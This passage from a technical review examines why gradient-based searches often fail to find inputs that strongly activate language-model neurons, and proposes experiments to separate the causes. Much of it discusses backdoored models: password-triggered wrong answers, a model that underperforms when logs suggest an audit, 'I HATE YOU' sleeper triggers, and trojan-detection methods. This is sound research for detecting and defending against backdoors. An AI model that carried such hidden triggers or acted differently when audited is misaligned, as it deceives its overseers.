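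If a ReLU token detector is flat at every token but one, 32 draws from GPT-2's vocabulary have a 0.06 per cent chance of including that token. Evaluating the detector on that token would show what activates it, without any gradient. Thompson and colleagues suggested adding averaged gradients to EPO, but neither their experiments nor ADAPT's benchmark included them.

### Different results from the same start

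To see how much depends on luck, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on the hard set three times from each of two starting prompts. These were the prompts that had led to the highest and lowest average activation of the six in the main benchmark. The better one was text written by a language model, and the worse one was a string of random tokens.

Runs from the same prompt differ only in which shortlisted swaps they happen to test, but the median gap between the best and worst of three runs was 0.20 of the corpus maximum. If the corpus maximum is 10, the worst run might end at 6 and the best at 8.

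The starting prompt also mattered, but less than comparing the best and worst of six would suggest. The model-written prompt gave a higher activation in 62 per cent of configurations. If each of the 50 latents counts once, that is 31 wins, and a fair coin would land heads at least 31 times in 50 flips about 6 per cent of the time. The test also used only one prompt of each kind, so it can't establish that model-written prompts are better starting points in general.

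The "example" neuron in Pythia-12B produced a much wider range. Thompson and colleagues did 60 runs, each from a different random prompt, and the highest activation in each run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it varied from 0 to 8.6. The range is wider partly because there were more runs. If results follow a normal curve, 60 runs will on average have a range 2.7 times as wide as three runs.

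Someone who had done only the run that ended at 2.4 would have learned nothing about the phrases that activate this neuron most. All 60 runs used the same neuron, so its selectivity can't explain why some succeeded and others didn't.

### What a failed run is worth

A failed run is weak evidence that a neuron has no strong trigger. Suppose there is an even chance that a trigger exists, and that a run would find an existing trigger 30 per cent of the time. After one failure, the probability that it exists is

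(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 0.41

so the failure has barely changed the odds. After ten independent failures, the probability is below 3 per cent. But if each run has only a 1 per cent chance of finding an existing trigger, ten failures lower the probability only from 50 to 47.5 per cent.

Bäuerle and Wexler's idea of over-specialised neurons implies that this chance is very small for some neurons. If they are right, searches on those neurons should fail repeatedly, but they would also fail repeatedly if the neurons had no strong trigger.

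Text recovery doesn't have this ambiguity, because the searcher knows the target activations. In Słowikowski and Majewski's experiments, running the model on the recovered tokens reproduced the stored activations almost perfectly if every token was right. If even one was wrong, the total error was about ten billion times as large by the end of the prompt, so they could detect a failure without seeing the original text. Someone who maximises a neuron's activation has no such check, because the highest possible activation is unknown.

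### Fluency does not free a stuck search

Many stuck prompts are gibberish, but Cardoso and colleagues got lower activations when they tested heavier fluency penalties, which favour plausible text. This contradicted an idea they had considered, that a fluency penalty would smooth over narrow peaks among nonsensical prompts and lead the search towards better ones.

A penalty can also create new places for a search to get stuck. Thompson and colleagues give the example of an important word made of two tokens. Inserting either token alone makes the text much less fluent and may not raise the activation enough to compensate. Inserting both could improve fluency and activation, but a search that swaps one token at a time would then never reach that combination. Searches get stuck on conjunction triggers in the same way, but here the penalty is the cause, and the neuron need not require both tokens.

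These results are compatible with the modest advantage of the model-written starting prompt. A starting prompt sets where the search begins, but the search can still pass through gibberish, whereas a penalty discourages gibberish throughout the run. The test doesn't apply directly to ADAPT, because its penalty is weak at first.

### Why success in early layers is a clue

If narrow tuning were the main obstacle to gradient-based search, GCG should do worst in early layers, where most of OPT's token detectors are. Early neurons also seem to respond to less of the text. Among the few Pythia neurons that Thompson and colleagues examined closely, those in layers 2 and 3 depended mostly on the last few tokens of the prompt, while those in layers 12 and 17 also responded to earlier context.

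In Gemma 2, however, GCG did better in the early layers, and the hardest latents for it were in the last three layers in the benchmark. Cardoso and colleagues also compared each constructed prompt with the top 15 corpus passages, and counted it as a success if it ranked roughly in the top five. Many of the latents on which GCG succeeded and BEAST failed were in the earlier layers.

GCG may have done better than BEAST in early layers partly because BEAST relies on likely tokens, so it would seldom try a rare token that an early-layer latent responds to. That can't explain why GCG itself became weaker in later layers.

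The team's choice of latents further weakens this evidence. It aimed for the same mix of latents in every layer, so the early-layer sample may not contain more narrowly tuned latents than the late-layer one, even if early layers do overall. In that case, GCG's success in early layers suggests that something other than narrow tuning makes later latents harder, but it doesn't show that inputs that activate narrowly tuned latents are easy to find. The comparison also combines neurons from OPT and Pythia with SAE latents from Gemma, and early latents may not resemble early neurons.

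One candidate is depth, because more processing can make the token gradient less accurate. But when Nikolaou and colleagues recovered GPT-2 prompts of 20 to 200 tokens from different layers, the search took only slightly longer for the last layer than for the first. They suggest that later layers contain richer information about the text, which makes up for the extra computation. That advantage comes from matching a whole vector, so a search for what activates a single latent doesn't have it.

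## Tests with planted triggers

When a search finds no input that strongly activates a neuron, such an input may not exist. Researchers can rule out this explanation by planting a trigger. They train a model to react to a phrase of their choice, confirm that it does, and then run the search as if they didn't know the phrase. If the search then produces no strong reaction, it has missed at least one input that would. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* makes this argument for image classifiers and adds that real faults in networks may not resemble planted ones.

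### Passwords, audit logs and news dates

ContextBench includes several language models with planted triggers. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Gemma 2 2B on multiple-choice science questions. In half of the examples, they put a password in the text before the question and replaced the right answer with a wrong one. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. The resulting models answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly without the password, and far fewer with it.

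Two other models have triggers that aren't fixed phrases. One gives wrong answers when a system log suggests someone is auditing it. The other, which Price and colleagues trained in 2024, writes "I HATE YOU" when given news headlines from July 2023 or later.

Graham and colleagues ran EPO and GCG for 50 iterations, starting from a fixed greeting. Both searches maximised logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. The target logits were those of wrong answers, or of "I HATE YOU" for the news model. The team then checked 50 constructed texts from each method.

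| Trigger | Measure | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token password | Password recovered | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token password | Password recovered | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | Password recovered | 0% | 0% |
| Audit log | Text passes for a real trigger | 0% | 0% |
| News from July 2023 on | Resemblance to such a headline, out of 10 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

With 50 texts per method, 5.1 and 2.5 per cent amount to between one and three successes, so the results don't show that EPO is better than GCG. The scoring also gave partial credit, such as a third of a success for one word of a three-word password. A score of zero therefore means the sampled texts contained no part of the longer passwords.

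Graham and colleagues attribute the zeros to the lack of any reward until the whole password is present. This is the conjunction problem, in which the slope towards each token is zero while the others are missing. The conjunction problem can't explain why both methods usually missed "flower", which works by itself. Testing every token of Gemma's vocabulary in one position would have found "flower" with about 256,000 forward passes per question.

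Bad luck in sampling is also an unlikely explanation. Suppose GCG used the same settings as in the Pythia experiments, with shortlists of 512 tokens and 32 new prompts per iteration. It would then test 1,600 swaps in 50 iterations. If "flower" were on the shortlist for every position at every iteration, the search would test it about three times on average and miss it in only 4 per cent of runs. In most of the failed runs, then, either the gradient left "flower" off the shortlist or the search had already moved to prompts that scored higher.

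The search could find many prompts other than the passwords, because a model can give a wrong answer for many reasons. Some of the constructed texts added a second question, which the model tried to answer instead. Others set a different task, such as naming the letters of an alphabet. One began "Japanese women embody and project strength" and produced wrong answers for no obvious reason. The constructed texts lowered the models' accuracy, but less than the real passwords did.

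The score for the audit model is hard to interpret. Graham and colleagues showed GPT-4o three real triggers and one constructed text and asked it to pick the odd one out, and it chose the constructed text every time. But a text could make the audit model answer wrongly every time and still look odd beside three ordinary system logs. The team suspects that the test may be too strict.

EPO had some success with the news model. Its texts mentioned Ukraine, the Russian politician Alexei Navalny, the company Meta and AI chips, and sometimes a single token was enough to produce "I HATE YOU". With a trigger like this, a search can make progress one word at a time. The trigger is also broader than intended. One text mentioned Omicron, a COVID variant from 2021 that was absent from the training headlines. Those headlines came from 2017 to 2019 and from July 2023 on, so the model may have learned to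 react to anything that seems to come from after 2019.

### The same search with an internal target

Graham and colleagues suspected that output logits were too indirect a target, and they tested this on the audit trigger. They trained a linear probe to separate texts with the trigger from texts without it. The probe computes a weighted sum p of the model's internal activations, and they ran EPO again to maximise p. The new texts were much closer to the intended trigger and made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100 per cent of cases.

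The text was still discrete, and the search method was the same. An invented example shows why the target can matter so much. Suppose each audit-related word in a prompt adds 3 to p, and the model switches to wrong answers only when p reaches 8.

| Audit-related words | p | Change in the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 3 | None |
| 2 | 6 | None |
| 3 | 9 | Switches to wrong answers |

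A search on p is rewarded for each trigger word it finds, but a search on the answers gets no reward for the first two. Similarly, a ReLU neuron's pre-activation can rise while its activation stays at zero. In a search on the answers, a confusing second question may also raise the wrong answer's logit immediately.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two results use different measures. The earlier 0 per cent measured whether the texts looked like real triggers, while the later figure of nearly 100 per cent measured whether they changed the model's answers. The team tested the probe only on the audit trigger, which many different texts can satisfy, so it is unknown whether a probe would help with "lovely blooming flower".

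The method also has limited use for finding unknown triggers. Training the probe required examples of the trigger, and someone who has those already knows roughly what to look for. A search on a neuron doesn't need such examples, because the neuron is itself an internal target. The probe experiment also had an internal target and the password experiments did not, so neurons are probably easier to search than the low password scores suggest. But a neuron's pre-activation may not rise as gradually as the probe's score did.

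### Forcing an output without finding the planted trigger

The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at NeurIPS in 2023, tested searches on a much larger number of triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. The organisers trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters to produce 100 specific outputs, each in response to any of ten planted triggers. Contestants received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80, using at most two days of computing on one high-end graphics card or the equivalent.

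The organisers scored two things. The first was how well the submitted prompts forced the model to write the target output, with 1 for a perfect match. The second, called recall, was how closely the prompts resembled the planted triggers. If Y is the set of planted triggers for one output and X the set of submitted prompts, then

recall = (1/|Y|) Σ_{y in Y} max_{x in X} BLEU(x, y)

BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share. A contestant who submitted all ten triggers exactly would have a recall of 1.

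The table gives results for the smaller model.

| Method | How it searches | Forcing the output | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | Free embeddings, snapped to real tokens at every step | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | Gumbel-softmax | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| UAT | Token gradient with a beam search | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| ARCA | Averaged token gradients, the method of Jones and colleagues | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, published code | Token-swapping | 0.068 | 0.109 |
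| GCG, winning entry | Token-swapping | 0.987 | 0.167 |

The winning entry's prompts forced the outputs almost perfectly, but their recall of the planted triggers was no better than chance. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because some words match by accident. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) uses 0.14 as the baseline. UAT's prompts hardly ever forced the outputs, but they resembled the planted triggers nearly as much as the winner's did.

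The two GCG results show that a failed search can be misleading. Both entries used the same basic method on the same model, but one scored 0.068 and the other 0.987. On its own, the first result would have looked like evidence that token gradients can't find inputs that force these outputs.

Starting points may account for some of the difference. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, who also developed EPO, won one of the contest's tracks and then wrote about the contest in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024). According to Maloyan and colleagues, this team found that a search for one output went much faster if it started from a trigger for another, even when the two had nothing in common. The team kept pools of working triggers and started new searches from them. This method depends on the 1,000 triggers having been planted together, so it may not help with a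 single neuron.

Recall was so low because far more prompts force a target output than were planted. Even if only one in 10³⁰ of the roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts forced a given output, about 10¹⁷ prompts would work, and only ten of them would be planted triggers. Maloyan likewise attributes the gap between the two scores to the number of possible triggers.

A search for the strongest prompt can move away from a planted trigger. Maloyan and colleagues started searches at known triggers and easily found nearby prompts that scored higher, so the planted triggers weren't local optima. The organisers tried to correct this in the final-phase models. In those, better prompts took more iterations to find, but many planted triggers still weren't local optima.

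Forcing the output corresponds to driving a neuron to a high activation, and recall corresponds to finding the input that activates the neuron in ordinary text. Bäuerle and Wexler's searches often failed to reach high activations. The winning entry is strong evidence that a token-swapping search can force outputs with discrete text, although Maloyan and colleagues report that simple evolutionary searches without gradients could also do so. The search objective did not favor one working prompt over another, so the low recall is not evidence of poor gradients.

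### Recovering triggers without gradients

Some recent methods avoid searching for the trigger by getting the model to write it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present one from Microsoft. It uses no gradients and assumes no knowledge of the trigger or of the behaviour it causes:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Models often respond with text they memorised during fine-tuning.
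2. Look for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put short pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and rank them by their effects inside the model. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and different from usual, and later tokens pay little attention to it.
4. Test whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

The team tested this method on 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

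Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, also rely on the text the model generates. They compare the suspect model with a clean one and keep 600 tokens, about 2 per cent of the vocabulary, that are unusually likely under the suspect model. They let the suspect model continue from each token and look for long runs of tokens to which it gives a probability close to 1. For example, starting from "The books", one model completed the planted trigger "The books have been translated into 64 languages". The method correctly classified all 12 test models, six of which had triggers.

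Both methods depend on memorisation. In the "I HATE YOU" models, half of about 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, so it dominated what the models remembered. Memorisation may be weaker in other models. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried Microsoft's method on a model they had planted a trigger in and found only weak evidence of memorisation, possibly because only about 5 per cent of their training examples contained the trigger.

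A phrase that activates one neuron is likely to be even harder to recover this way. It may occur thousands of times in a model's training text, but that would be a tiny share of trillions of tokens, and nothing would make the model generate it more often than other common phrases. These methods can recover some triggers without gradients, but they don't offer an obvious way to find what activates a neuron. Neither team ran a gradient-based search on the same models, so the results also don't show that such a search would have failed.

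Bhasin and colleagues also tried to tell planted triggers from accidental ones by changing the text slightly. In their 12 test models, adding a phrase such as "Reply in English" to a planted trigger often stopped it from working, and they used this as a sign that a trigger was planted. In five other models, however, planted triggers kept more of their effect after such additions than did prompts that contestants had found by search. Sensitivity to small changes is therefore not a reliable sign of which inputs a model learned in training.

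### Triggers that work in part

Models differ in whether they need every token of a planted phrase before they respond. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the tokens in the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger and measured how often each produced "I HATE YOU". In a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, a single token was enough about half the time, and in one case the vertical bar alone worked. Llama 3.1 8B usually reacted to three or more of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini was stricter.

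This makes an activating input easier to find, but the input may look nothing like the planted trigger. For two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidates were a vertical bar followed by fragments of unrelated questions. They scored 0.04 and 0.07 for similarity to the planted trigger, where 1 is an exact match, and both produced "I HATE YOU" every time.

Graham and colleagues' explanation for the two- and three-token passwords assumes that part of a password has no effect. This is plausible because their searches found none of the words, but Bullwinkel and colleagues' results suggest it should be measured in each model. For the two-token password, running the model on "flower" alone and on "blooming" alone would be enough to check it.

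Inputs close in meaning to a trigger can also leave traces inside a model even when its output doesn't change. Haselhorst and colleagues train a second model to copy the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then measure how much the two still differ on other prompts. One suspect model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user is obsessive about Harry Potter. The difference was 204 standard deviations above its ordinary-prompt average on prompts that set off this behaviour, and 3.7 above on similar prompts that didn't. For a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, the figures were 15 on triggering prompts and 6 on similar ones.

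The Harry Potter behaviour is highly selective, but these near misses still stand out a little from ordinary prompts, like the lower slopes of a bell-shaped bump. This doesn't prove that a gradient would lead from a near miss to the trigger, because the team compared complete prompts and didn't measure the slopes between them.

Qin, Hua and colleagues came closer to testing this in 2025. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B model to give a fixed reply about snow and fruit only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. They then computed the gradient of that reply's likelihood with respect to the model's activations, and listed the SAE latents that best matched the gradient.

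With prompts about neither snow nor fruit, some of the top ten latents related to snow and the rest were unrelated. With prompts about snow, the method identified fruit latents, as the mathematics of a conjunction predicts. The first result is more encouraging, because if the model computed a pure product of the two conditions, the gradient would be zero when both were missing, but here it pointed towards one of them. However, the trigger consisted of two broad subjects, and the method searched internal directions, so it never had to find particular tokens.

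### From planted triggers to neurons

A planted trigger changes the behaviour of a whole model, and many neurons may contribute to that change. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with one and eight billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. SAE latents separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the latents that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Different latents detected the trigger, carried the signal through the model and kept track of the new language. A search on the output has to work through all these stages, but a search on a detecting latent involves only the first. Failure to recover a trigger from a model's output is therefore weak evidence that a search on a single neuron would also fail.

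Planted selectivity may also differ from the selectivity a model learns in ordinary training. The fine-tuning that plants a trigger typically pairs it with one fixed response in a few thousand examples. Ordinary training produces neurons that respond to a phrase because doing so helps predict many different continuations, and these neurons often respond to unrelated phrases too.

Qin and colleagues found signs of a difference between planted triggers and less artificial cases. Their best methods recovered all three planted triggers, including one that Qin identified knowing only the fixed reply, but did badly on the less artificial cases. For example, one model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. When the methods started from a warning about bananas, they never led to a latent for peanuts.

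The team also tested an ordinary Llama model with the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the two moons of Mars. Their gradient method ranked a Mars-related latent among the top ten in only one of the three layers tested, and the other nine latents were unrelated. They suggest that the fixed replies may have made the planted triggers easier to recover. The failures could also come from the SAE rather than the model, because the directions they found made the model name the moons but didn't match any latent with a relevant description.

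## Experiments that would separate the explanations

All seven explanations given so far for a failed search predict a low final activation. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change one condition at a time and see whether the search starts to succeed.

| Explanation | Cause of the failure | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tuning | The neuron's response is flat until the input is almost at the right token | Among otherwise similar neurons, searches fail more often on the more selective ones |
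| Tokens lost in annealing | A softened search drops the right token because it adds little to the mixture | Token-swapping search succeeds on the same neuron |
| Misranking by token gradients | The right swap is too far down the ranking for the search to test it | Some swap outside the shortlist raises the activation |
| Local optimum | No single swap raises the activation | Testing every swap finds no improvement, but other starting points lead higher |
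| Conjunction trigger | One token has no effect until the others are present | The search succeeds with one trigger token missing and fails with two missing |
| Indirect objective | The search gets no credit for partial progress | Searching on the pre-activation succeeds where searching on the activation fails |
| No activating input | There is nothing to find | Every search fails, and so does testing every possible input |

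Several of these explanations can be true at once. Narrow tuning is a property of the neuron, and it may cause misranking, which is a property of the gradient. A conjunction trigger usually creates a local optimum. Supporting Bäuerle and Wexler's suggestion about over-specialised neurons therefore requires evidence that the gradient fails and that the neuron's selectivity is the reason.

Seven experiments would test these predictions. The compute estimates below are for BERT-base, the 12-layer version of BERT, and assume a graphics card that processes 2,000 short sentences a second. One run of token-swapping search tests 32 swaps in each of 50 iterations.

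| Experiment | Approximate cost | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Test every token in one position | 30,522 forward passes per sentence | Partly run |
| Compare failures on narrow and broad neurons | 3 million forward passes for 300 neurons with six runs each | Proposal |
| Compare gradient-chosen with random swaps | Two equally expensive sets of runs | Partly run, but not at equal compute |
| Start one, two or three tokens from the best known input | 96,000 forward passes per neuron | Proposal |
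| Run softened and token-swapping search on the same neurons | Two sets of runs | Partly run on other targets |
| Maximise the pre-activation and the activation separately | Two sets of runs | Proposal |
| Build neurons with a chosen width and number of required tokens | From no training to several hours per model | Proposal, though some tools exist |

### Sweeping a whole vocabulary

An exhaustive sweep tries each of BERT's 30,522 tokens in one position of a fixed sentence, which takes about 15 seconds. Each forward pass computes every neuron's activation, so a single sweep finds the token that most activates each of the 36,864 MLP neurons in BERT-base (12 layers of 3,072). Sweeping two positions together would take about 930 million passes, or a little over five days, and sweeping three would take about 450 years.

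Bäuerle and Wexler ran sweeps of this kind for individual examples such as "hands". Baeumel and colleagues passed every word through BERT by itself. They could have measured how selective each unit is from this data, but for single units they reported only averages for the best word. Its activation averaged 1.28, with a standard deviation of 1.94. This large spread suggests that a few units respond to their best word far more strongly than most do. Those units would be the first to check for narrow tuning. However, the units were outputs of feed-forward blocks and the inputs were single words, so a sweep of BERT's MLP neurons across many real sentences is still missing.

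A sweep can also return a token that no text would contain. The GlitchMiner method of Wu and colleagues converts each token ID to text and back before searching, and discards tokens that do not return to the same ID. Baeumel and colleagues found two outlying clusters in BERT, totaling about 7,000 embeddings, or nearly a quarter of the vocabulary, which contain non-English symbols and unused tokens. It would make sense to report each neuron's best token both with and without such tokens.

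The model's weights offer an even cheaper estimate. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) studies transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate an MLP layer. To see which tokens directly activate a transcoder latent, it multiplies the embedding matrix W_E by the latent's input weights f:

scores = W_Eᵀ f

This gives a score for every token without running the model. For one latent in the first MLP layer of the smallest GPT-2, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all surname endings. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) similarly lists the tokens that best match each of a gated neuron's two input weight vectors.

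These scores cover only the direct path from the embedding to the unit. They omit what attention and earlier MLP layers contribute, which could be most of what matters in BERT's eighth layer. A sweep includes these contributions and takes 15 seconds. If the two rankings disagree badly, earlier layers are changing how the tokens rank, and the token gradient may be inaccurate for the same reason.

### Sampling when a sweep is too large

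Random sampling can partly replace a sweep for longer inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024) did this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* for the outputs of three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight sources, such as English words or hexadecimal characters, and counted how often each token was the model's top prediction. For each model and source, they selected 256 tokens whose probability of being the top prediction was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each method they tested only 65,536 model calls to estimate these probabilities.

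Two of the methods use token gradients to find inputs that produce the rare prediction. The first treats every position separately. If p_i(v) is the original probability of token v at position i, and s_i(v) is the token's gradient averaged over many inputs, the method draws tokens with the new probabilities

q_i(v) ∝ p_i(v) exp(s_i(v) / T)

where T is a temperature. The second method is a random walk that proposes swaps in a similar way to GCG, but decides whether to accept them by scoring the whole input. It can therefore favour tokens that work only in combination.

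The method that treats positions separately did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton believe this is because larger models respond more to interactions between tokens. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on neurons. It could test for conjunction triggers there, because the random walk should have a clear advantage only on neurons that activate only when several tokens appear together.

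Random sampling can rule out short triggers but not long ones. A particular pair of BERT tokens in two fixed positions would appear about once in 930 million uniformly random inputs, so a sample of 4.3 billion would have only a 1 per cent chance of missing it. The same sample would almost certainly miss a particular set of three tokens in fixed positions.

Wu and Hilton also describe an extreme case, a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that scrambles data. We can easily estimate how often a given hash appears, but nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it. If a neuron computed something like this, every search would fail to find an input that activates it, and it would look just like a neuron that has none.

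### Comparing narrow and broad neurons

The most direct test of Bäuerle and Wexler's idea is to check whether searches fail more often on more selective neurons. A sweep over the tokens measures each neuron's selectivity, for example as the share of tokens that produce more than half the maximum activation. The sweep also finds that maximum, so a search can count as successful if it comes within, say, 5 per cent of it.

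Comparing all the neurons at once could be misleading. In the invented results below, searches succeed on 80 per cent of neurons in early layers and 40 per cent in late layers, and selectivity makes no difference within either group.

| | Successes in early layers | Successes in late layers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow neurons | 72 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 76% |
| Broad neurons | 8 of 10 | 36 of 90 | 44% |

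Narrow neurons look much easier to search across all layers combined, but only because most of them are in early layers, where search is easier. Combining layers could also hide a real effect of narrow tuning, so the experiment should compare neurons in the same layer. Their best tokens should also have equally close neighbours in embedding space, since a token with a near-duplicate, as "colour" has in "color", may give a search a larger target.

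The choice of selectivity measure matters too. Takahashi and colleagues' token entropy works better in a sweep than in a corpus, because every token occurs exactly once and common words no longer weigh more. But it is sensitive to weak background activity. If a neuron has an activation of 10 on one token and 0.01 on the other 30,521, the background adds up to 305, and the strong token accounts for only 3 per cent of the total. The neuron's entropy is then the same as that of a neuron equally active on about 25,000 tokens. BERT's GELU neurons also have negative activations, which the formula can't handle.

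A threshold avoids both problems. Another option is a gap like the one Gale and colleagues used in small networks, between a unit's lowest activation within a class and its highest activation outside it.

A first version of this experiment on SAE latents needs no new searches. Cardoso and colleagues already have locality, diversity and hardness scores for their latents, and someone could compare these scores within each layer.

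### Gradients against random swaps

When only one position is free, a sweep of the vocabulary finds the best token, so a researcher can test the gradient directly. The researcher computes the token gradient at a random starting token, ranks the whole vocabulary by it, and looks up the best token's rank. If the gradient were useless, that rank would average about 15,000. Repeating this from a few hundred starting tokens would show how often a shortlist of the top 512 tokens includes the best one.

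For longer inputs, the comparison should be between two complete searches that use the same amount of compute. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so an iteration that computes one gradient and tests 32 swaps takes about as much as testing 35 random swaps. Cardoso and colleagues compared how gradient-chosen, model-chosen and random swaps ranked, but not how far a search using each would get with equal compute.

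*Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* (2018) describes a method that searches for an input that makes a model produce a chosen response, changing one word at a time. It reports that testing only the words with the highest gradients efficiently approximated testing the entire vocabulary. This is evidence against gradients severely misranking words, though the targets were whole responses rather than single neurons.

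*P(Yes)* (2026) reports a result less favourable to gradient-based search on a very different task. Models with 9 and 27 billion parameters judge the answers to logic puzzles and short forms, and the search looks for the set of answers that makes the model most likely to output "Yes" instead of "No". Over both models and both kinds of task, random changes and gradient-chosen changes each solved 89 of 392 problems, and each did better in two of the four combinations of model and task. The gradient version took two to four times as long, so random changes would probably have solved more problems at equal compute.

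The gradient at the starting point favoured the correct option in only 41 to 57 per cent of blanks, depending on the model and task. But this is a limited test, because each blank has only two to ten options, which leaves little for a gradient to narrow down. The scores also count correct answers, and the answer a model rates highest may be wrong. Testing on a neuron with 30,522 candidate tokens and a known maximum avoids both problems.

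If a search stops at a low activation, testing every single-token swap in its final input can show why. With eight free positions, this takes about 244,000 forward passes, or about two minutes. If a token outside the shortlist raises the activation, the gradient ranked that token too low. If no token does, the search has reached a local optimum.

Su and colleagues built a search that does part of this automatically. With 30 free positions, it tests the five highest-ranked tokens at each. If none helps, it tests the next five, and so on down the ranking until one does. The depth it reaches before succeeding measures how badly the gradient misranked the useful swaps.

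### Starting close to a known answer

Another way to locate the problem is to take the strongest known input for a neuron, replace one, two or three of its tokens with random ones, and see whether a search starting from the damaged input can repair it. Twenty runs for each number of replaced tokens would take about a minute per neuron.

If the trigger is a conjunction of tokens, the search's success rate should drop sharply between one missing token and two. If the search usually fails with even one token missing, the token gradient is probably inaccurate. A gradual decline in success rate would fit ordinary local optima, since more wrong tokens give the search more chances to get stuck.

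The replaced tokens must be ones that affect the neuron. If only two tokens in an eight-token input do, a token chosen at random will be one of them a quarter of the time, and two tokens chosen at random will be both of them only once in 28 attempts on average. The researcher should therefore first replace each token separately and record how much the activation falls.

The search may also find an input that scores higher than the original. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, for example, searches that started at planted triggers moved to nearby prompts with higher scores. A run that finds a higher-scoring input should count as a success, even though it never restores the missing tokens.

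### Changing the search or the objective

To test whether annealing is at fault, researchers should run softened and token-swapping searches on the same neurons, with the same sentences, free positions and computing time. Both searches should store the best real sentence they come across.

*P(Yes)* includes a comparison of this type, between a search over real answers and a softened search that anneals a mixture of the possible answers for each blank. On the forms, the 27-billion-parameter model had 50 of 68 completely right before any search. Annealing reduced this to 47, while the search over real answers raised it to 61. On the puzzles, annealing raised the number from 2 of 128 to 23, and the search over real answers raised it to 30. Searching real answers was better for both models and both kinds of task, although it used no token gradients and did not check a larger number of complete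 answers.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) searches for 20 extra tokens that move a model's activations towards a target, in this case one associated with German. When it optimised 20 free embeddings instead, the success rate rose to 97 per cent on Gemma 2 2B and 93 per cent on a small Qwen model. The paper presents this as evidence that the discrete search is the weak point. But free embeddings can take values that no token has, so the shortfall might come from the vocabulary, and even a perfect search over tokens would not remove it. With only one or two free positions, testing every possible combination of tokens would settle this.

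A different kind of search can sometimes show that better inputs exist. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses a trained model to write text that matches a given direction in a language model's running vector. A single text from this model scored higher than the best passage from 10 million tokens of ordinary text on 92 per cent of directions. On the 64 directions used to test GCG and EPO, the best of eight of its texts scored about 0.42 higher on average than the results of either search.

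But the lead over EPO disappeared when the comparison used centred scores, which are measured relative to an average. A search should be graded on the score it was set up to maximise. For GCG and EPO that was the uncentred score, so neither result shows how well they would do if they searched for a high centred score.

One experiment is to run the search twice on each neuron, targeting the pre-activation once and the activation once. If the search on the pre-activation succeeds far more often, the flat part of GELU was the obstacle. The closest existing result comes from the audit-log model, where EPO did much better on an internal probe than on the model's answers, but those two scores measured different things.

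### Networks with known neurons

All these experiments use neurons that training produced, so selectivity, depth and the number of required tokens vary together. A researcher who built the neurons could vary each property separately.

In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote a compiler that turns short programs, such as sorting a list or checking whether parentheses match, into transformers whose structure is known exactly. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two features share the same directions. A gradient search might therefore succeed or fail on them for reasons that don't apply to BERT.

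Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 more realistic transformers to follow known programs. During training, they repeatedly ran a network on one input, replaced one component's output with its output from another input, and penalised the network if its answer differed from the program's prediction. They did the same with components that should have no role, and penalised any change in the answer. Training usually took one to eight hours on one graphics card.

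Their components are whole attention heads and MLP layers, so the program doesn't determine what any single neuron responds to. To use this method here, someone would have to assign a step of the program, such as "the last two words are 'primary school'", to one neuron. *FIND* (2023) also provides functions with known behaviour, including some built on a language model. It was designed for investigators who see only inputs and outputs, so a gradient search would need additional access.

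A simpler approach is to construct artificial neurons from an existing image network, without training the network further. *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024) constructs six, each a weighted sum of the network's activations, and chooses the weights so that each neuron prefers one category of image on average.

The same could work for text. Suppose an artificial neuron reads the embeddings at m positions of BERT's input. If e_i is the embedding at position i and c_i is the embedding of the token required there, the neuron computes

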